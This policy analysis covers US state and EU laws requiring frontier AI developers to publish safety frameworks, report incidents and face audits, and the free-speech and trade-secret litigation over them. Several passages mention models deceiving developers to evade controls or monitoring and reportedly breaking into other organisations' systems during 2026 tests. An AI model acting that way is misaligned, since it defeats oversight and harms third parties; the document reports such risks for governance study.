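Outsiders cannot see a company's operating procedures, so they are unlikely to notice when it breaks its framework. Employees are better placed to notice. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An earlier draft would also have protected contractors.

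### Incident reports and internal use

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have qualified, since it is not known to have hurt anyone. Legislators narrowed some categories to cases of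 actual harm during the bill's passage.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The information in that report must be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which model it was.

SB 53 restricts disclosure even more for internal deployment. A developer must publicly describe in its framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will circumvent oversight, but the findings of those assessments are confidential. A large developer sends the emergency office a summary of its findings every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public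 records law does not cover the summaries. SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries.

An earlier version of the bill would have made more of this public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the changes made to address opponents' concerns included removing internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Yet in the same analysis, the committee calls the confidential summaries particularly important, because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release and the published reports cover only released models.

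The Legislature formally justified secrecy on the grounds that information in these documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of an unrepaired weakness, but a weaker one for withholding everything, including whether a company did an assessment at all. The business groups wanted less reporting even to the state. They called the quarterly schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might try to steal the summaries from the emergency office.

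The developer must send a summary of "any assessment", but this wording does not directly require it to make one. The duty to assess comes from the framework, which the developer writes. If a framework promised only one assessment a year, the developer could probably comply while having no assessment to summarize in the other three quarters.

### New York's amended law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on December 19, 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have let state officials read a developer's safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. Hochul signed a replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It removed both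 provisions and brought the law closer to California's.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and covers the same ten subjects. Its framework requirement is slightly stricter, because the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

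Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but no information about safety. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

New York, like California, keeps summaries of internal-use assessments confidential, although its officials may share them with other government bodies. The exemption from New York's public records law appears to cite the wrong section. It covers internal-use reports made under section 1421, but developers file them under section 1422. A requester could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't apply, but a court might well conclude that the legislature meant to protect the reports, and other exemptions may protect trade secrets anyway.

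Section 1429 of New York's law also lets the state office that runs it consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information about past incidents and "sharing plans and protocols". Of the three state laws, this one comes closest to a power to demand operating procedures. The limits of this power are uncertain, since a developer could argue that permission to "consider" a requirement is not permission to impose one. If the office did propose such a rule, New York's administrative procedure act would generally require it to take public comment on what developers must disclose, though still not on the developers' own rules.

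The state has been preparing to enforce the law. The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services. Infobae reported in *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) that Hochul said in September she was considering additions to the law, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for models. The state has since opened a registration portal, and large developers have until January 1, 2027 to register. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review.

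Experts may also review the frameworks more closely in New York than in California. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review them, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. But under the RAISE Act, companies do not need DIGIT's approval to use a framework, so a critical review would put pressure on a company without obliging it to change anything.

### Audits in Illinois

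Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from that date, but the main duties, to publish and follow a framework, begin on January 1, 2028. The Act sets no separate start date for incident reporting or for the reports that accompany a model's release, so those duties presumably begin in 2027.

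From 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California's nor New York's law requires. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect sensitive information, the developer may require the auditor to read documents at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

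The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. For the first time, the public would regularly get evidence from someone who had compared a developer's published framework with its operations.

The audit tests whether a developer complies with the law's transparency section, including the duty to follow its framework, but not whether the framework is any good. A company with low standards could meet them all and receive an excellent report. State officials may also see no more of the audit than the public does, because the law lets them request only a redacted version. It would then be hard for them to judge whether the developer had redacted too much.

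Since dropping audits from SB 53, California has returned to outside checks with SB 813 and AB 1405, of September 2026, which concern the people who do the checking. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. Such measures may make audits more trustworthy, but they do not give the public a draft framework to comment on.

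### The European Union's approach

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

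A signatory writes a framework and, within five business days of confirming it, gives unredacted access to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The company also sends the office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally before putting the model on the European market. Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

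The American states take roughly the opposite approach, requiring developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions, but giving officials no clear right to the full version. A journalist would learn more from the American rules than from the European ones, which would reveal more to a regulator with enough expert staff. A legislature could combine the two.

The table compares the four regimes for large developers. Internal-use summaries are the confidential risk summaries described above.

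| Regime | What is public | What is filed confidentially | Who checks | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Redacted framework; report with each model release; material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 15 days | The Attorney General can sue; no compulsory audit | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California, with the framework "in detail"; a list of registered developers | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | DIGIT runs the law and the Attorney General can sue; no compulsory audit | January 1, 2027 |
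| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California; a summary and redacted copy of each audit report; a list of registered developers | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | An independent auditor every year; the Attorney General can sue | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk | Full framework; model reports; reports of serious incidents | The AI Office; in most cases independent evaluators as well | Duties under the AI Act since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |

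A developer that operates everywhere will often find it simplest to write one framework that meets the strictest wording. The three state laws make this fairly easy because they share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws as an emerging common model of state regulation.

### What is missing by the standard of agency rulemaking

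A large AI developer in California has 30 days after a material change to its safety framework to publish the new version and its reasons. If it decided on March 1 to raise the threshold at which it restricts a model's help with biology, it could apply the new threshold that day and, if the change was material, would have until March 31 to publish. A federal agency making a comparable binding rule would normally have to go through notice and comment, then wait 30 days before the rule applied.

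The required justification slightly resembles an agency's statement of basis and purpose, but an agency writes that statement after reading objections. SB 53 sets no standard for a developer's justification, so a company could write that it changed a threshold based on experience, and the Attorney General probably could not do anything about so thin an explanation.

Critics cannot legally force a developer to answer them. Under all three state laws, members of the public can report a suspected critical safety incident, and a developer must provide some way for people to contact it but does not have to reply. Only the Attorney General in each state can sue for the main civil penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private lawsuits. Even the Attorney General can only claim that a developer failed to publish, misled people or broke its own rules. Critics could not bring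 a lawsuit like EPIC's over airport scanners, because developers have no duty to consult.

The European code gives outsiders no vote on a company's framework either, although they helped write the code itself. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups. This process is closer to notice and comment, but it applies to the general standard, not to each developer's procedures. Under the code, a company that updates its framework must record how and why it did so. The AI Office sees that record, but the public may see only a summary.

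Companies would probably reply that the technology moves too fast to wait for a comment period, and sometimes they would be right. A developer that discovers a failed safeguard should replace it the same day, and SB 53's 30-day rule allows that. But the rule treats a decision to weaken a safeguard for commercial reasons the same way, even though only the urgent repair needs to take effect before anyone can object.

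### Federal proposals and the dispute over preemption

No federal statute requires AI developers to publish a safety framework. If Congress passed one, it could add to the three state laws or preempt (replace) them. The dispute over preemption began before any of those laws took effect. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". New York's and California's laws could both conflict with this effort, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The order also calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt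 conflicting state laws. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act eight days after the order was issued, as Alston & Bird noted.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To override one, the administration needs an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation, or a court ruling that the statute is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. Until it gets one of these, developers still have to comply with state law. A court might strike down a publication duty on free speech grounds, but that argument is separate from preemption and would apply to a federal disclosure law too.

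The usual argument for preemption is that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. That argument is weaker for safety frameworks than for many other subjects, because the three states copied so much from one another. Their laws differ on incident deadlines, registration and audits, but a company can comply with all three by reporting within 72 hours and hiring an auditor. A better argument is that catastrophic risk is a national problem and that the federal government has classified information and technical staff that a state emergency office lacks. Anthropic accepted part of this argument in its letter on SB 53, writing that the federal government would ideally handle the subject but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed.

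The state laws would let developers meet some or all of their state duties by complying with a federal standard. California can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is equivalent to its own or stricter, and developers that meet it then satisfy the state's reporting duty. New York has a similar provision but still requires copies of the reports. Illinois would let developers comply with a designated federal standard instead of the whole Act, provided that the standard also requires comparable independent audits. Developers cannot currently use these provisions because no equivalent federal standard exists.

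Several federal proposals would require testing as well as, or instead of, publication. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). Anthropic proposed a draft law in October, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation put forward its own plan that month. The leading companies now support some federal regulation, but a company may do so partly because it hopes national rules will displace stricter state ones.

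The White House has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is not enforceable in court. An external auditor could be valuable, as in Illinois, but Illinois law also requires developers to publish the auditor's report and fines those that do not hire one.

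The effect of a federal statute on public disclosure would therefore depend on what it required. If Congress preempted the state laws but enacted a publication duty at least as strong as California's, the public would lose little and gain a rule that applied in all 50 states. If Congress preempted them and required only confidential testing, developers could legally stop publishing their frameworks in the United States, and the three states' Attorneys General could no longer hold them to what they had published.

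## Can a government compel publication despite free speech and trade secret rights?

A legislature can probably make AI developers publish the safety frameworks they already follow. It would have more trouble making them publish detailed operating procedures or written answers to their critics. The First Amendment restricts laws that compel speech, and the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets. Both limits apply to the states as well as to Congress. The closest case so far, over a California law on training data, was still before a federal appeals court in late November 2026.

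### Three levels of First Amendment review

When the government makes a company publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech, even if the information is true and mundane. Whether the law survives depends heavily on which of three tests the judge applies. The table is based on the account of these tests in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

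| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law survives |
| *Central Hudson* review (intermediate scrutiny) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Hard to predict |
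| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law fails |

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission, because an advertiser has only a minimal constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own services. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court struck down New York's ban on electricity companies' advertising that promoted the use of electricity, because the ban covered more speech than the state's interest in saving energy could justify.

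Judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends. Many courts have applied it to all kinds of factual disclosures, including cigarette warnings and country-of-origin labels on meat. A minority of judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements. Judges also disagree about what counts as commercial speech. The narrow definition covers only speech that proposes a sale. A safety framework doesn't do that, so a developer challenging SB 53 would want the narrow definition, while the state would want a broader one that includes facts customers might use to choose a product.

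### Disclosure duties that failed

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) made disclosure laws harder to defend. California required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and partly because abortion was a controversial topic. The notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, since California could have advertised its services itself.

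Unlicensed centres had to disclose in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court found this duty unjustified and unduly burdensome, even though the disclosure was plainly factual. The majority also wrote that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or uncontroversial factual disclosures about commercial products. Defenders of AI disclosure laws can rely on that passage, although a safety framework involves much more judgement than a warning label.

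Later courts have disagreed about what counts as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that required shops to warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket. People disputed the danger, but the warning did not make retailers take sides in a heated political argument. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a law that made developers print a warning that it could would be vulnerable to the same objection. SB 53 instead has developers describe their precautions in their own words.

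The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* is more directly relevant because it concerned a law about company policies. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to send the Attorney General their terms of service twice a year and to report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Attorney General would publish the reports. A trial judge had allowed this under *Zauderer*, but the appeals court applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report on those categories and found that it probably violated the First Amendment.

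The panel accepted that a company's existing terms and moderation policies might be commercial speech. It objected to making the company explain itself under politically loaded headings that the state had chosen. California settled the case in February 2025, giving up that part of the law but keeping the duty to post terms of service.

In another 2024 case, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services report on the risks their products posed to children and how they planned to reduce those risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court did not treat these reports as commercial speech because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. The requirement is quite similar to a duty to assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it would have made companies judge what other people might lawfully say and read. Testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent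 involves much less of that judgement.

### xAI's challenge to the training data law

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover at least 12 topics, including the sources of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law applies to models released since January 2022 but exempts systems used solely for security, for flying aircraft, or for national defence.

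xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted what it described as a limited disclosure that revealed no trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted their own summaries and did not sue. Both summaries were general, OpenAI's especially so. If the Attorney General accepts them as sufficient, xAI will have trouble arguing that the law really forces developers to give up secrets.

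xAI made three claims in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). First, it argued that disclosure would take its trade secrets without payment, because rivals could use information about its datasets to copy its models. Second, it argued that the law compelled speech on the basis of content and viewpoint. To support the viewpoint claim, it cited the exemptions and a passage in the legislative record about finding bias in training data. Third, it called the law unconstitutionally vague, because a company could not tell whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages".

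On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law. To get a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest public account of his reasoning.

Bernal agreed that xAI was entitled to sue, because it did not want to disclose anything more and California had not promised not to enforce the law against it. But he found the trade secrets claim too abstract. xAI had explained why a dataset could be valuable to a competitor, but had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were unusual. xAI also conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, so xAI might do better if it later described some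 of its own specifically, perhaps in a sealed filing.

On speech, Bernal started from a Ninth Circuit rule that applies strict scrutiny to requirements to disclose something directly to the public, unless the speech is commercial. He thought the summaries probably were commercial because they would help people compare available AI models. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the passage on bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and the statute didn't require developers to provide information about bias.

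The judge was inclined to regard the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the case was so far from misleading advertising. He thought xAI's claim that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data strained credulity, but he could not yet tell whether the law required more than necessary. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but not a likelihood.

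The vagueness claim failed for lack of evidence. Bernal observed that xAI used the word "dataset" freely in its own complaint, so it could not credibly claim that nobody in the industry knew what the word meant.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that facts to help people choose between AI models were "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reported.

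An opposing brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, answers xAI's main arguments. xAI argued that commercial speech only proposes a transaction, and that it had no economic motive to publish the summaries. The group replied that a drug company has no economic motive to list side effects either, yet courts treat the list as commercial speech. xAI also wanted to limit *Zauderer* to misleading advertising. Ninth Circuit precedent supports the group on this point, because the court held in the Berkeley phone case that *Zauderer* applies even when there is no deception to prevent. Bernal's choice of the stricter test is hard to reconcile with that decision.

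The group also pointed out that xAI, at the hearing before Bernal, had likened training data to ingredients to argue that it was a trade secret. That comparison helps California on the speech claim, because courts routinely uphold ingredient labeling requirements.

The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which argued for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. xAI wants strict scrutiny, so the court could apply any of the three levels of review. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment victory for xAI could endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling that AB 2013 is too vague, or that it takes xAI's trade secrets, would threaten those laws less.

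The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned the court's recent decisions on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes. The court had not published a decision as of November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Even if California wins the appeal, xAI can gather more evidence and try again before Bernal.

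### Drug prices and climate reports

An Oregon law makes drug manufacturers report details of certain prices and price increases to a state agency, which publishes most of the information. The agency normally withholds trade secrets but may release one if it decides the public interest requires disclosure. In *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, decided on August 26, 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld the law against speech and takings claims by the drug industry's trade association. The court reasoned that the reports gave buyers product-specific facts in a market where sellers knew far more. AI developers also know much more about their models than their customers do, so the decision helps California.

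The ruling may not last. The association asked the Supreme Court to review both halves of it, in a case now named *PhRMA v. O'Day*. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, whether it should take the case. Morgan (2026) writes in *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* that the Court does this for only about a dozen petitions a year, usually because it is seriously interested. Morgan works for a group that litigates for businesses, but the Court's request is a matter of record.

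Court rulings on California's climate disclosure laws have been mixed. SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report the financial risks they face from climate change. A trial judge declined to block either law in August 2025. The Ninth Circuit then suspended SB 261 in November, so thousands of companies no longer had to meet its January 1, 2026 deadline (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted*, 2025).

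In autumn 2026, the appeals court allowed part of SB 253 as commercial speech but kept SB 261 and SB 253's Scope 3 duties suspended, according to Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* The court thought the suspended duties were likely unconstitutional but did not finally decide the point. The duties it allowed concern emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, which the company can work out largely from fuel and electricity records. Scope 3 covers emissions by the company's suppliers and customers, which require far more estimation.

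FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that the judges were looking for a line between standardised factual data and narrative that depends on a company's judgement. Such a line would make AI safety laws harder to defend, because a safety framework is mostly narrative. SB 261 is probably the closest of these laws to a safety framework requirement, since it requires companies to describe a serious risk and what they are doing about it.

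### When publishing a trade secret is a taking

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. Trade secrets are a narrower category than "confidential" business information under FOIA's Exemption 4, so a document that an agency may withhold under that exemption is not necessarily property.

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on trade secrets. To sell pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data on their effects on health and the environment. The Supreme Court held that the data could be property and that disclosure by the government could destroy that property. Whether the government had to pay Monsanto depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each set of data.

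From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so disclosing secrets submitted in those years would be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted before 1972, when the statute contained no such guarantee. It also found none for data submitted after 1978, because the statute then openly allowed the agency to release safety data, and Monsanto could submit the data on those terms or stay out of the market. The Court still refused to stop the agency from publishing data submitted from 1972 to 1978, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards.

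In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), by contrast, the full First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, ruled for cigarette companies challenging a Massachusetts disclosure law. The law required them to report each brand's ingredients in order of weight and let the state publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The lead opinion weighed three factors from an earlier Supreme Court case, *Penn Central*: the economic harm to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations, and the character of the government's action. Publication would have made it much easier for rivals to copy a valuable blend, and a state that wanted to destroy such a secret had to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

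Massachusetts had also argued, in effect, that companies accepted disclosure by continuing to sell cigarettes there. The court did not think the right to keep selling a lawful product was the kind of benefit that Monsanto had received. The Supreme Court took a similar view of selling raisins in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), but it described *Monsanto* as a case about selling hazardous substances and disclosing information about those hazards.

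A court would have to decide which of these precedents fits AI. The state would compare a frontier model with a pesticide, because in both cases it wants information about danger. A developer would answer that it needs no licence to release a model, so the state gives it nothing in return for its secrets. The state's argument seems stronger if a law covers only safety information. Training data is a harder case, because a list of sources may help a competitor without revealing much about risk.

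A disclosure law's timing also affects trade secret claims against it. xAI began building models in early 2023, before legislators introduced AB 2013, and could argue that it had relied on existing trade secret law. Sokhansanj thinks the law's reach back to 2022 strengthens the company's claim. A legislature can avoid most of this difficulty by covering only documents that developers write after the law passes. The Oregon ruling on drug companies held that firms in a highly regulated industry could not reasonably expect secrecy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026). AI developers worked under relatively few rules until recently, so that reasoning may not yet apply to them.

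xAI would prefer to skip the balancing altogether. It argues that forced disclosure is automatically a taking, because the right to exclude others is the whole point of a secret. It relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. If courts accepted the analogy, a state would have to pay whenever it made a company publish a real trade secret, however useful the information was to the public.

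### A duty to publish the safety framework

Publication is the safest of the three duties to impose, at least if the law allows redactions and lets companies describe their own practices. The takings claim is weak because SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from the published version, a provision Sokhansanj calls a safety valve, and because a company cannot claim secrecy for policies it has voluntarily posted for years.

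The First Amendment claim is more serious. A developer would argue that the state has defined a contested idea, "catastrophic risk", and forced the company to discuss it, much as California did with hate speech in AB 587. The developer may believe that the danger is exaggerated, and publishing a plan to deal with it lends the idea some credence. The developer could also argue that much of the framework has little to do with commerce, because most customers don't choose a chatbot by reading about loss of control in a laboratory. The suspension of SB 261 makes the First Amendment claim stronger than it was a year earlier.

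California's best answer comes from *X Corp.* itself, where the judges accepted that existing policies might be commercial speech. A framework describes to customers and investors the conditions under which the company will sell a model. Developers also reach their own conclusions. A developer can write that it considers a risk remote and therefore takes few precautions, and still satisfy the publication duty. And the risks in SB 53 are deaths and large-scale damage from a product, which are closer to the subjects of traditional safety regulation than opinions about hate speech are.

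xAI has helped the state here. It complained in its motion that AB 2013 "does not compel developers to alert the public to risks or dangers", and said that test reports would be more useful to consumers than lists of data. The limited disclosure it cited there was its own *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, dated December 30, 2025. A company that makes those arguments against a training data law will find it harder to call a safety disclosure useless.

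If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, the state could easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. The dispute would be over whether the law is narrowly tailored to that interest. A developer could argue that a confidential filing with a regulator would protect the public equally well without forcing the company to publish anything. The state would need evidence that publication achieves more than a confidential filing, for example that outside researchers find errors that officials miss.

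A legislature can make a disclosure law easier to defend with fairly modest changes in drafting. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise lawmakers to ask for facts rather than judgements, tie disclosures to products, and avoid imposing the government's framing of contested issues. This suggests that a law requiring developers to publish a framework should ask which tests they run, what result triggers a safeguard, and who decides. A request for the company's overall opinion of catastrophic risk would be harder to defend.

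### A duty to publish operating procedures

Operating procedures are more factual than a framework, which should help the state. An instruction that two named officers must approve a release, or that software must scan certain logs every hour, contains no opinion on anything controversial. If a court regarded such instructions as information about the product, *Zauderer* might well apply.

The developer's best speech argument would be that the duty is too burdensome and poorly tailored. Customers have little use for a staff manual. A company that must publish its internal instructions may also write fewer or vaguer ones, and courts applying *Zauderer* ask whether a duty chills speech. Some disclosures would even defeat the state's purpose. Publishing a monitoring trigger, such as the imaginary laboratory's limit of 20 suspicious questions, would help people evade it, so the duty would be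 hard to defend as directly advancing public safety.

The number 20 may not be a trade secret, because a rival could choose its own number. The takings claim is stronger for procedures that cost money to develop and that competitors could copy, such as a method for testing biological capabilities or for detecting a deceptive model. For those procedures, *Reilly* supports the developer's claim, particularly if the law allowed no redactions and covered procedures written before it passed.

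The state would reply that it wants information about a hazard, as in *Monsanto*, and that a public framework is of limited value if nobody can see whether the company has working rules behind it. Both points are fair, but they support giving a regulator or auditor access at least as strongly as they support publication. A law could reasonably require a public summary of each procedure and reserve the full text for officials. If a law required full publication, a court would probably strike down part of it, and the state might have to compensate companies for trade secrets disclosed under the rest.

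### A duty to publish reasons for rejecting comments

Unlike a federal agency answering public comments, a private developer has a free speech right to refuse to answer critics. Of the three duties, this one is the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished a company's policies from its "opinions about and reasons for those policies", as quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology. A written answer to a critic consists almost entirely of opinions and reasons. The critic would also choose the subject, so a developer could have to take a public position on whether AI will destroy jobs or whether a rival is reckless.

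Two cases give the state some support. Drug companies complain that the Oregon law makes them justify their pricing decisions (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*), but the Ninth Circuit upheld it. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, applied *Zauderer* to a federal rule requiring companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. It accepted that a company's reasons for its own transaction could be factual and uncontroversial, although it later threw out the rule on other grounds. A state could argue that a developer's reasons for choosing a safety threshold can also be factual and uncontroversial, since the developer may give any honest reason.

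A developer would answer that the reasons in those cases concerned a price or a purchase, whereas public comments on AI safety would draw it into a political debate. That distinction is persuasive for broad criticisms but less so for technical ones. If someone points out that a threshold is ambiguous, the company can reply without expressing a political view.

Trade secrets would be a smaller problem than free speech, because a developer could usually give an honest reason without revealing how a safeguard works. To reduce the speech problem, a legislature could limit the duty to significant technical comments on the developer's own procedures, and require the developer to state only whether it changed the text and which tests or data it relied on. A regulator could publish the comments itself, so that the developer would not be compelled to say anything.

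## What have published safety frameworks revealed, and what should stay confidential?

Published safety frameworks have let outsiders compare developers, notice when a company weakens a promise, and accuse a company of breaking its own rules. They reveal much less about whether the safeguards work. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and nobody could have learned from the frameworks that those tests were unsafe. Developers have good reasons to keep some operating procedures confidential, especially the details of monitoring and security, but weaker reasons to hide how many employees can use an internal model, what the company forbids it to do, or whether anyone has tried to defeat the safeguards.

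### How strong are the commitments?

In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Six other companies, including Mistral in France, had made the same promise but had not kept it.

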